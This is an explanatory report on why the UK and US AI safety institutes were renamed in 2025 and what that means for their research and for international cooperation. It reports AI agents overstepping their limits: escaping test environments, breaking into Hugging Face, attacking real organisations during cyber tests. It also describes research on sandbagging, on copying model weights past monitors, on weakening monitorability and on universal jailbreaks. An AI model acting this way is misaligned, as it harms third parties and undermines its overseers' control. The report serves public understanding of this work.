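# The 2025 Renaming of the UK and US AI Safety Institutes and Its Meaning for International Cooperation

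## What were the AI safety institutes, and how does safety differ from security?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advises on their risks. Most cannot license a model or block its release. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. In 2025 both institutes and the international network of such bodies dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the network changed its name in December. By November 2026 the US body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). "Super intelligence"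 is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

How much these changes matter depends on what the institutes did under their old names and on what "safety" and "security" mean. Governments and researchers use both words in more than one way.

### The first institutes

The British institute began as a small team inside government, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, describes its task as testing the safety of new types of AI. The US had announced its own institute a day earlier, according to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). According to the U.S. Department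 of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has long developed technical standards. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and to work with similar institutes in allied countries, including the British one.

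The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the fullest early account of what such a body should do. It states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it.

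The government gave two reasons for doing this work itself. Most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. An evaluator can't judge whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, for example, without knowing what help would be useful.

In the same document, the government said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The government also warned that evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities. Researchers try to prevent this with capability elicitation, a set of techniques for getting a model's best performance in a test.

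Japan set up a comparable institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped it with the British and American institutes as a "first wave". The paper found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three worked through research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were central to each.

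Despite their similarities, the institutes differed in their work and funding. By October 2024, only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had detailed plans, and Japan's intended to use other institutes' tests and do no research and development of its own. Britain had put about £100 million into its institute, while the US institute had $10 million for 2024–25. According to ABC News, the US budget was still $10 million a year in November 2026, about one-eighth of the British budget.

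Other governments fitted the model less well. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and France put more weight on innovation. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, an overview from a European think tank, identifies the EU AI Office as the one body with regulatory powers, because it enforces the EU's AI Act. The other institutes could guide regulation but not make it.

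Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in this lack of power. A small expert body without regulatory duties can move quickly, avoid some political fights and recruit people who might not join an ordinary ministry. The US institute, for example, hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered a method of training models with human feedback. But such a body depends on companies for access to their models. Araujo and colleagues thought government status helped secure that access, since companies that refuse voluntary requests risk stricter rules later.

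Some critics thought the institutes were too close to industry or duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. Others thought the institutes were too narrow, but disagreed about whether they should pay more attention to innovation and national competitiveness or to fairness and bias. The governments that later renamed the institutes sided with the critics who wanted more attention to innovation and competitiveness. The US added "Innovation" to its institute's name, and British ministers said that theirs would not focus on bias.

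Cooperation between the institutes became more definite at a second summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The countries, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

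The leaders said they might work together to share information about what models can do and where they fail, monitor harms and incidents, exchange or jointly create evaluations and data sets, and build shared technical resources. They also aimed to form an international network. Each government could decide how much to do, because the text said the steps "may include" these activities and applied several of them only "as appropriate". The network formed in November 2024, and its members described themselves as "technical organisations" in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

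### Three ways to do harm with one skill

Suppose a developer trains a model to find software flaws so that companies can fix them. The same skill can cause harm in several ways.

- A criminal may use the model to find a way into a hospital's records.
- A hospital technician may ask the model to check a live server, and the model may crash the server by mistake while it tests a flaw.
- The technician may tell the model to examine only a copy of the server, and the model may break into the real one because that is a quicker way to finish the task.

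The criminal's act is misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The model may work exactly as its developer designed it to.

The break-in against instructions is a sign of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Under this definition, a model can be misaligned without any hostile purpose if it goes about its task in a way that people did not intend.

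In a similar event in July 2026, an agent (a program that carries out a series of actions on its own) running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. Headlines described the agent as "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected that word in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, the agent did what its operators had asked, and cheated to do it. His objection is a reason to doubt that the agent rebelled, but the event still fits the broader definition of misalignment, because nobody wanted the agent to finish its test by attacking another company.

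The crashed server is harder to classify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended even though its goals still match what people want. The crash was a pure malfunction if the model simply misjudged the effect of its test. If it understood the risk and went ahead regardless of the technician's wishes, the crash looks more like misalignment. An investigator could not tell which had happened from the damage alone. The distinction matters because fixing misalignment would not prevent ordinary malfunctions.

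Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which one or more systems must operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If the flaw-finding model ignored a stop command for an hour before engineers cut its power, the incident could meet the EU definition but would not meet the stricter one.

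Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but people can also lose control in other ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could cause enough disruption to deprive people of control without any system gaining it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a "passive" form, in which human control weakens because people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. For example, a hospital loses a little control when it no longer employs anyone who can check its AI software, even if the software has always worked as instructed.

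### What safety and security cover

In its broad sense, AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including unintended harm. AI security means protecting against hostile actors. Researchers draw the line between them in different places.

One way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Under this distinction, harm caused by a criminal is a security issue, and harm from an accidental crash is a safety issue.

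Safety and security can also be distinguished by what needs protection. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the outside world, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. The British founding document of 2023 drew much the same line and included both in its scope. AI safety covered harms that were "deliberate or accidental", while AI security meant protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. In the government's terms, a criminal who used a flaw-finding model against a hospital would therefore have posed a safety problem. It would also have been a security problem if the criminal had stolen the model or tricked it into ignoring its model safeguards, the protections that developers build in to prevent harmful use.

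The two fields also call for different methods, as Qi and colleagues explain. For accidents, testers can often estimate how frequently a failure occurs and judge whether that rate is acceptable. But a flaw that appears by chance once in a million uses may work every time for an attacker who has learned how to trigger it, so security specialists tend to plan for the worst case. A model's safeguards may prevent most accidental harm and still fail against a determined attacker.

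"Security" can also mean national security, the protection of a country and its people from serious threats, and this is the main meaning behind the new names. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the British name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned the renamed American center to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, though it also called for guidelines to make AI systems themselves more secure. Much of what British officials had classed as safety in 2023, such as the risk of AI helping someone make a chemical weapon, now counted as security, although the dangers were the same.

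The table sets the three cases against these meanings.

| Case | Safety | Security of the AI system | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital | Yes in the broad sense; no if safety covers only unintended harm | Only if the criminal steals the model or defeats its safeguards | Yes, if the attack is serious enough |
| The model crashes a server by mistake | Yes | No, since nobody attacked the model | Only if the damage is very large, as in the failure of a power grid |
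| The model breaks into a server against instructions | Yes | Not in the usual sense, although the server's owner suffers a security breach | Depends on whether the government counts threats that come from the model itself |

The last cell is the least settled. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the British renaming, the technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. So a security institute can study misalignment if its government defines "security" broadly. It is less clear why such an institute would study an everyday mistake that harms a few patients and involves no malicious person.

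Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks without saying so, while officials took the phrase to mean accidents alone and left attacks out. A security label creates a similar risk that accidents will be left out.

A new name can change which problems an institute works on, which partners it has and what it may publish, though it does not by itself alter the work. These changes affect how the institute can cooperate with other countries. Two institutes can compare results on misalignment only if both still study it. A body that works mainly with defence and intelligence agencies may find it easier to work with close allies than with the wider group that met in Seoul. Its staff could publish, at little risk, how often a model that finds software flaws crashes servers, but the exact steps that defeat the model's safeguards would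 help criminals as much as foreign colleagues. The question is how far the new names changed these institutes' problems, partners and publications, and what countries can still do together as a result.

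## What did Britain change in February 2025, and what stayed the same?

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He also gave it a team to study criminal misuse, tied it more closely to defence and cyber security bodies, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But in the government's press release he said that the institute's work "won't change".

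The institute's publications since then are consistent with what he said on most subjects. It stopped publishing on bias. Its work on misalignment and loss of control grew, although some press coverage had suggested that it would drop that work.

### What Kyle announced

The criminal misuse team was the only new unit. It works with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images.

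The institute's security ties were less new than the press release suggested. In it, the government said the institute "will also partner" with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. It also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority on cyber security. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the defence laboratory was already working with the institute. Its scientists were helping to assess "dual-use" abilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. He had a point, since the government had originally created a state institute partly because the work needed secret knowledge.

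In the same letter, Kyle said he had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one that anyone can download and run. The institute's remit had included open models since 2023, so the new part was the reference to a model's origin. Kyle explained this addition in a written statement to both Houses (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), saying that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to examine models from every jurisdiction.

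The statement also described a smaller audience for the institute's research. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world". Kyle now promised to share its research "with our allies". In practice, the institute also kept up wider contacts, including with the other members of the international network.

### Bias research under the old name

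Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His account conflicts with the record on bias. When the UK government launched the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The founding paper listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four areas for early evaluations.

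Researchers then carried out such evaluations, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) described two of them in February 2024. In the first, they repeated an earlier study of image-generating models, using the same prompts on newer models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some models still answered the prompt "a poor white person" with images of people whose faces were mostly not white.

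The second was a new test of career advice. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers, varied their sex and their parents' occupations, and asked a language model to recommend a career as a friend might. One of these teenagers liked French and history. If the profile included affluent parents, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and work as a historian in only 4%. With less affluent parents, the shares were 13% for diplomacy and 74% for history. The researchers chose career advice because bias in it could plausibly affect what a person later earns.

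Kyle's description describes the institute's work as a whole more accurately. In early 2024, the institute planned to test new models before release in four areas: misuse, autonomous systems, model safeguards and societal impacts. Bias was only one part of the work on societal impacts. The institute also said that its future societal work would focus on psychological effects and on how AI affects what people believe. The move away from bias had therefore probably begun before ministers announced it.

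### Research since the renaming

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is its first full list of priorities under the new name. The table compares these priorities with those of 2023–24 and with what the institute has published since.

| Subject | Priority in 2023–24 | Priority in May 2025 | Published work since the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Grew, especially in 2026 |
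| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes, but without details | Too little is public to judge |
| Fraud and other crime | Only as part of misuse in general | Yes, as a separate subject | New |
| Loss of control and misalignment | Yes | Yes | Grew |
| Weaknesses in model safeguards | Yes | Yes | Grew |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Grew |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, as "societal resilience" | Continued in a different form |
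| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | None in the institute's list of posts |

A rough count of blog posts supports the last column. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from the twenty months after it. Judging by titles and summaries, about 17 of the later posts are mainly about misalignment, loss of control or the oversight of AI systems, compared with one or two of the earlier posts. Eight later posts, all from 2026, are mainly about what models can do in cyberattacks or cyber defence, while only one earlier post was about cyber abilities alone. No later title or summary mentions bias or discrimination.

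These numbers measure what the institute publicised, which may differ from how its staff spent their time. The institute also grew, so a subject could get more posts and still make up a smaller share of its work.

The cyber research shows that Kyle's instruction on foreign models had some effect. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The British institute also found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

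For its work on crime, the institute and other government bodies wrote a set of requests for technical help, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Researchers reworded the requests many times and put them to several models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged clear limits in this early version, which used only text, asked each question once, and measured whether a model complied rather than whether its answer would be of practical use to a criminal.

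Social research also continued. The agenda included manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots and the effects of relying on AI across the economy. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reported a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Other projects covered chatbots' answers to voters' questions and AI's effect on productivity at work. The exclusion of "freedom of speech" evidently did not rule out research on political persuasion.

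### Misalignment and loss of control

In his letter, Kyle kept risks from the models themselves in scope, and the institute's research was consistent with this. In the press release, however, ministers named only risks from malicious people. On the day of the announcement, Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the possibility of "AI running amok", which was a natural but mistaken reading of the press release.

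The May 2025 agenda assigned a team to find out whether models could defeat the controls that people place on them, and whether they would try. One of its projects was a set of 50 tasks that measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. One task tests whether a system doing a legitimate job can also copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a second model detecting it. The team also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. This matters to a security institute because a model that hides its skill at cyberattacks would make the institute's misuse tests unreliable too.

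The institute also funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend, through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The programme started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners brought the total to £27 million by February 2026. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. One of these projects came from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is designing an AI system with less capacity to pursue hidden aims.

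Companies, charities and other governments contributed to the £27 million, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI, so the total does not measure the government's own commitment. But the institute runs the programme and helps to choose the projects. It also describes misalignment as a security problem, in line with its new name. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's call for applications, asks how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security".

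A test in 2026 showed how closely misuse and misalignment can be connected. The institute was measuring how useful a model could be to a cyber attacker, and it gave AI agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise, which was a failure of alignment. The institute later published an examination of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an attack that nobody had approved.

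The AI Security Institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it limited internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of the work by 1 October with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). This partnership was useful for preventing unintended harm.

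Two reports from 2026 cover this kind of oversight. The first, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from companies, governments, universities and non-profits. It examines how AI systems might become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

The second, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 2 December 2026 and reported what the institute found when it looked for such changes in models awaiting release. Developers often use one model to monitor another. The monitoring model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it misbehaving. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable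 were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also wrote that "alignment is not solved".

This report studies models that act against their users' wishes, using early access to unreleased models. An institute that had effectively abandoned safety would have had little reason to write it.

### Money, staff and secrecy

The institute's budget gives less support to the government's February 2025 description of it as "revitalised". In October 2025, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation (DSIT, 2025). The department described the money as enough to maintain current operations.

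The government changed course a year later. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for the institute, twice its planned annual budget. Security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had pressured ministers to act. The increase came twenty months after the renaming, so the incidents explain it better than the renaming does.

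Outsiders cannot tell from either sum how much goes to each subject, but grants offer a partial view. The first fund launched under the new name was worth £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. It covered misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and protection of society against new threats. In October 2024, a call under the old name had offered grants of the same maximum size for research on AI's risks to society. The Alignment Project is much larger than the £5 million fund, which is further evidence that misalignment did not become a minor subject.

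Staff numbers are harder to compare. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 technical staff that May. A year later it called itself the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research", but did not give a number in its agenda. It still used "safety" to describe its work after removing the word from its name.

Chemical and biological risks are the most important area of the institute's work that the public cannot judge. The institute left this work out of the 2025 agenda and said it could not publish all its methods and aims. Two October 2026 posts on biological AI models are a small exception. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the institute's joint exercises with national security bodies changed its other work.

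This secrecy began before the renaming. In February 2024 the institute was already keeping its test methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results, and it planned to publish only some of its findings. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

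That changed somewhat in December 2025, when the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced models. The institute's testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding one took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, an improvement of about 40 times. Even so, testers found a way past every system's safeguards.

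The institute published more as the AI Security Institute than it did as the AI Safety Institute. A foreign government can learn from the report how fast models are improving, but to reproduce the tests it would need methods that the institute does not share.

### Why the government changed the name

Beaumont wrote in his review of 2025 that the institute had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit", which the new name reflected. The public can see from the name which dangers ministers consider most serious. But the list of subjects did not get shorter. The institute had four areas for evaluation in early 2024, and its 2025 agenda named six areas of risk, including crime and the resilience of society. Its remit became more focused mainly because it no longer included bias.

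Kyle also connected the change to economic growth. The government had published a plan to expand the use of AI a few weeks earlier, and he argued that Britain could not get the benefits without dealing with the risks. In the press release, the government said the institute would raise public confidence and so encourage businesses to adopt AI. The institute's 2023 founding paper contains the same argument, that better safety would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI, so growth does not explain why ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in the name.

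The third explanation is political. Days before the Munich announcement, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. At the summit, JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not "AI safety", and warned against too much caution.

The United States objected to excessive regulation. Meyer reported that many observers thought the declaration's references to inclusive AI also made the United States unlikely to sign. The British government instead cited concerns about global governance and national security. Meyer read the renaming as part of a British strategy to fall into line with President Trump.

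The timing supports Meyer's reading, and so does the decision to single out bias, a subject the Trump administration disliked. Britain also had a practical reason to avoid a quarrel over vocabulary, because its institute relied on voluntary access to American companies' models and the US government was one of its main partners. This does not prove that ministers wanted to please Washington. If they did, they tried to do so mostly through the name and the treatment of bias. They kept the research on loss of control, the part of the old safety agenda that fitted least well with Vance's speech.

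### Defence ties and the meaning of "safe"

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to advanced AI for defence (Khlaaf, 2025). She warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the models or extract sensitive training data, and she welcomed research on these dangers. But she feared that superficial tests would make military AI systems look ready when they were not, and she asked for evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

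Kyle described the defence ties differently. In his account, the laboratory's scientists help to judge what AI models can do in fields such as chemistry and biology, to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Neither his letter nor the press release charged the institute with approving AI for the armed forces. If the institute advises on military uses in private, outsiders can't tell how thorough its tests are.

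Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate government unit made the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models. The institute has since entered research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI helps to fund its grants. Despite these ties, the institute has published unwelcome findings about its partners. In September 2026, for instance, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The published findings don't show, however, whether the institute has withheld others.

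Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI researchers have taken over the language of safety engineering without its standards. They start with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. In this tradition, a risk threshold is the level of danger above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which engineers could then compare with a design.

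Starr thought that experts should estimate the risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. He also thought it matters how a society counts harm. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day lose in total, but a society that cares about individuals will treat the first case as worse. Starr observed that autocratic governments and military organisations give more weight to the welfare of the whole than democracies do.

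Khlaaf and West argue that no such public decision has taken place for AI. AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" have filled the gap with their own ideas of acceptable risk, distorted by a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction. They use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in weaker senses, so an AI system can appear to meet a standard that nobody has set. Governments may then put it into weapons or power grids too early, which would reduce security in the name of protecting it.

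Most of this argument is about American military policy, but one part applies to the British institute. Since 2024, under both of its names, the institute has promoted safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In older fields, engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets an agreed threshold, but advanced AI has no agreed threshold.

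The government has responded by claiming less. It said in 2023 that the institute would not declare any system safe, and in 2025 that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to recommend policy. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offered to help develop good practice for companies but said it did not seek to impose requirements. Claiming less protects the institute from the charge of certifying unsafe systems, but it leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the main concern of Khlaaf and West.

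Starr's method would not settle that question for every kind of harm. A yearly death rate suits accidents better than misuse, because attackers seek out the rare flaws that Qi and colleagues warned about. Replacing "safety" with "security" does not solve the problem either, because an institute's name does not determine whether it sets a threshold.

### Where the work on social harms went

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation in London, told Meyer that bias, discrimination and invasions of privacy are established harms of AI, and that the government had promised to deal with them through the AI Safety Institute. He saw a risk of "leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

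The institute continued to study persuasion, dependence on chatbots and AI's effects on work, so part of this fear did not come true. On bias, Kyle's letter cited two other programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports projects that try to reduce bias and discrimination, and the "AI assurance" work is meant to help organisations across the economy adopt AI responsibly.

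As Kyle described them, neither programme replaces what the institute could do. Companies gave the institute access to new models before release, so its researchers could have looked for bias before millions of people used them. A school might use assurance methods to check the careers software it buys. But the 2024 test found the bias in the underlying language model, which many products can share, and Kyle did not say who would look for it there.

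## What did the United States change in June 2025?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST and continued testing models for dangerous abilities. Lutnick also assigned it to compare American AI with that of rival countries and to resist foreign regulation of American technology, tasks that had no counterpart in the British announcement.

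### Before the announcement

The institute's future had been in doubt since January, when President Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. The repeal ended a system that had required companies to share safety data on advanced models with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It did not abolish the institute, but in February, after press reports of planned cuts, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for."

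In early March, before officials renamed the institute, NIST sent the institute's partner organisations a new research agreement. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned a different name, which kept the word "safety". The final name was therefore a late choice. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

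### The new mandate

Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd because the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, also found the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick wanted the center to hold AI systems to national security standards (Carvão, 2025).

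According to the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, the center leads unclassified tests of whether AI models could endanger the country. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It develops test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies.

Much of the list concerns other countries' AI. The center assesses what "adversary" systems can do, how widely people use foreign AI, and where the international competition stands. It also looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make software act against its user.

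The center is also the main point of contact in government for companies that want to test or study commercial AI systems. Its agreements with these companies are voluntary, and so are the technical standards it helps industry write. In slides dated a week after the announcement, NIST (2025) again described the center as a point of contact and said it would work with NIST's existing AI programmes.

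Finally, the center represents American interests abroad. Lutnick told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. This complicates its place in the Network. The EU AI Office, another member, enforces the EU's AI Act, so the center may have to cooperate on measurement with a body whose rules it is supposed to oppose. The center also tests models from the companies it represents abroad.

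### How it differed from the British change

| | United Kingdom, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for "safety" | "Security" | "Standards and innovation" |
| Main dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Test models from every jurisdiction | Compare American and "adversary" systems |
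| Risks from the models themselves | Included, according to Peter Kyle's letter | Named only for adversaries' systems, as "covert, malicious behavior" |
| Foreign regulation | No task | Guard against it |

Both governments wanted evaluations of weapons and cyber risks, and both linked AI security to economic growth. But Lutnick treated growth partly as a competition and wanted the center to measure who was ahead.

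The American wording also treats the same technical problem differently depending on where a model comes from. A model that behaves well in tests but later carries out a hidden harmful aim poses the same problem whether a Chinese or an American company trained it. The June mandate's explicit instruction to look for such behaviour covers only adversaries' models. The center may also examine American models for it, but nothing in the list requires this.

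The Trump administration went further on social harms than Britain, which had removed bias from the work of a single institute. In July 2025 the White House published its national AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan encouraged NIST to delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. That framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that uses AI, so the change would affect far more than one center.

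### What counts as a demonstrable risk?

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but his examples suggest that a risk can count before it has caused harm. If the word covered only harms that had already happened, the center would have to wait for a biological attack before studying how AI might help with one. Evaluators can demonstrate a risk without an attack by asking a model for help with a dangerous procedure and judging the answer.

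Some work on loss of control would meet the same standard. For instance, the British institute's tasks on self-copying show whether a model has the skills to spread across the internet. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model would use those skills against its developer's wishes, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. The "passive" form of loss of control would not show up in a test of a single model.

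There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because a center with about $10 million a year cannot study every imaginable danger, and results from repeatable tests are easier to defend to companies and to Congress. But waiting for evidence is more dangerous for some harms than for others. A government can learn from a small cyberattack and repair its defences before a larger one, but it could not do that after a loss of control over AI with no clear way to recover.

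The administration still included safety in its AI plans. According to the House Science Committee, the Action Plan recommends that the center, the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA prioritize AI "control", which the committee explains as keeping AI systems under human control, and also work on interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed this as a security measure, since armed forces and intelligence agencies cannot safely depend on systems that behave unpredictably.

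The center's research also touched on misbehaviour. Its blog has an article about cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which matters for misuse tests as well as for misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which showed that unapproved attacks by AI agents were no longer hypothetical. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" still remained, word for word, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page after the center's later renaming.

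### Agreements with developers

The old institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024), the agreements covered "capabilities and safety risks". The center kept both partnerships but renegotiated the terms to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

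In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described the results of such a partnership. The center and the British institute had looked for security problems that could expose the two companies' AI systems to attack, and the companies then made improvements. The companies published the details in blog posts.

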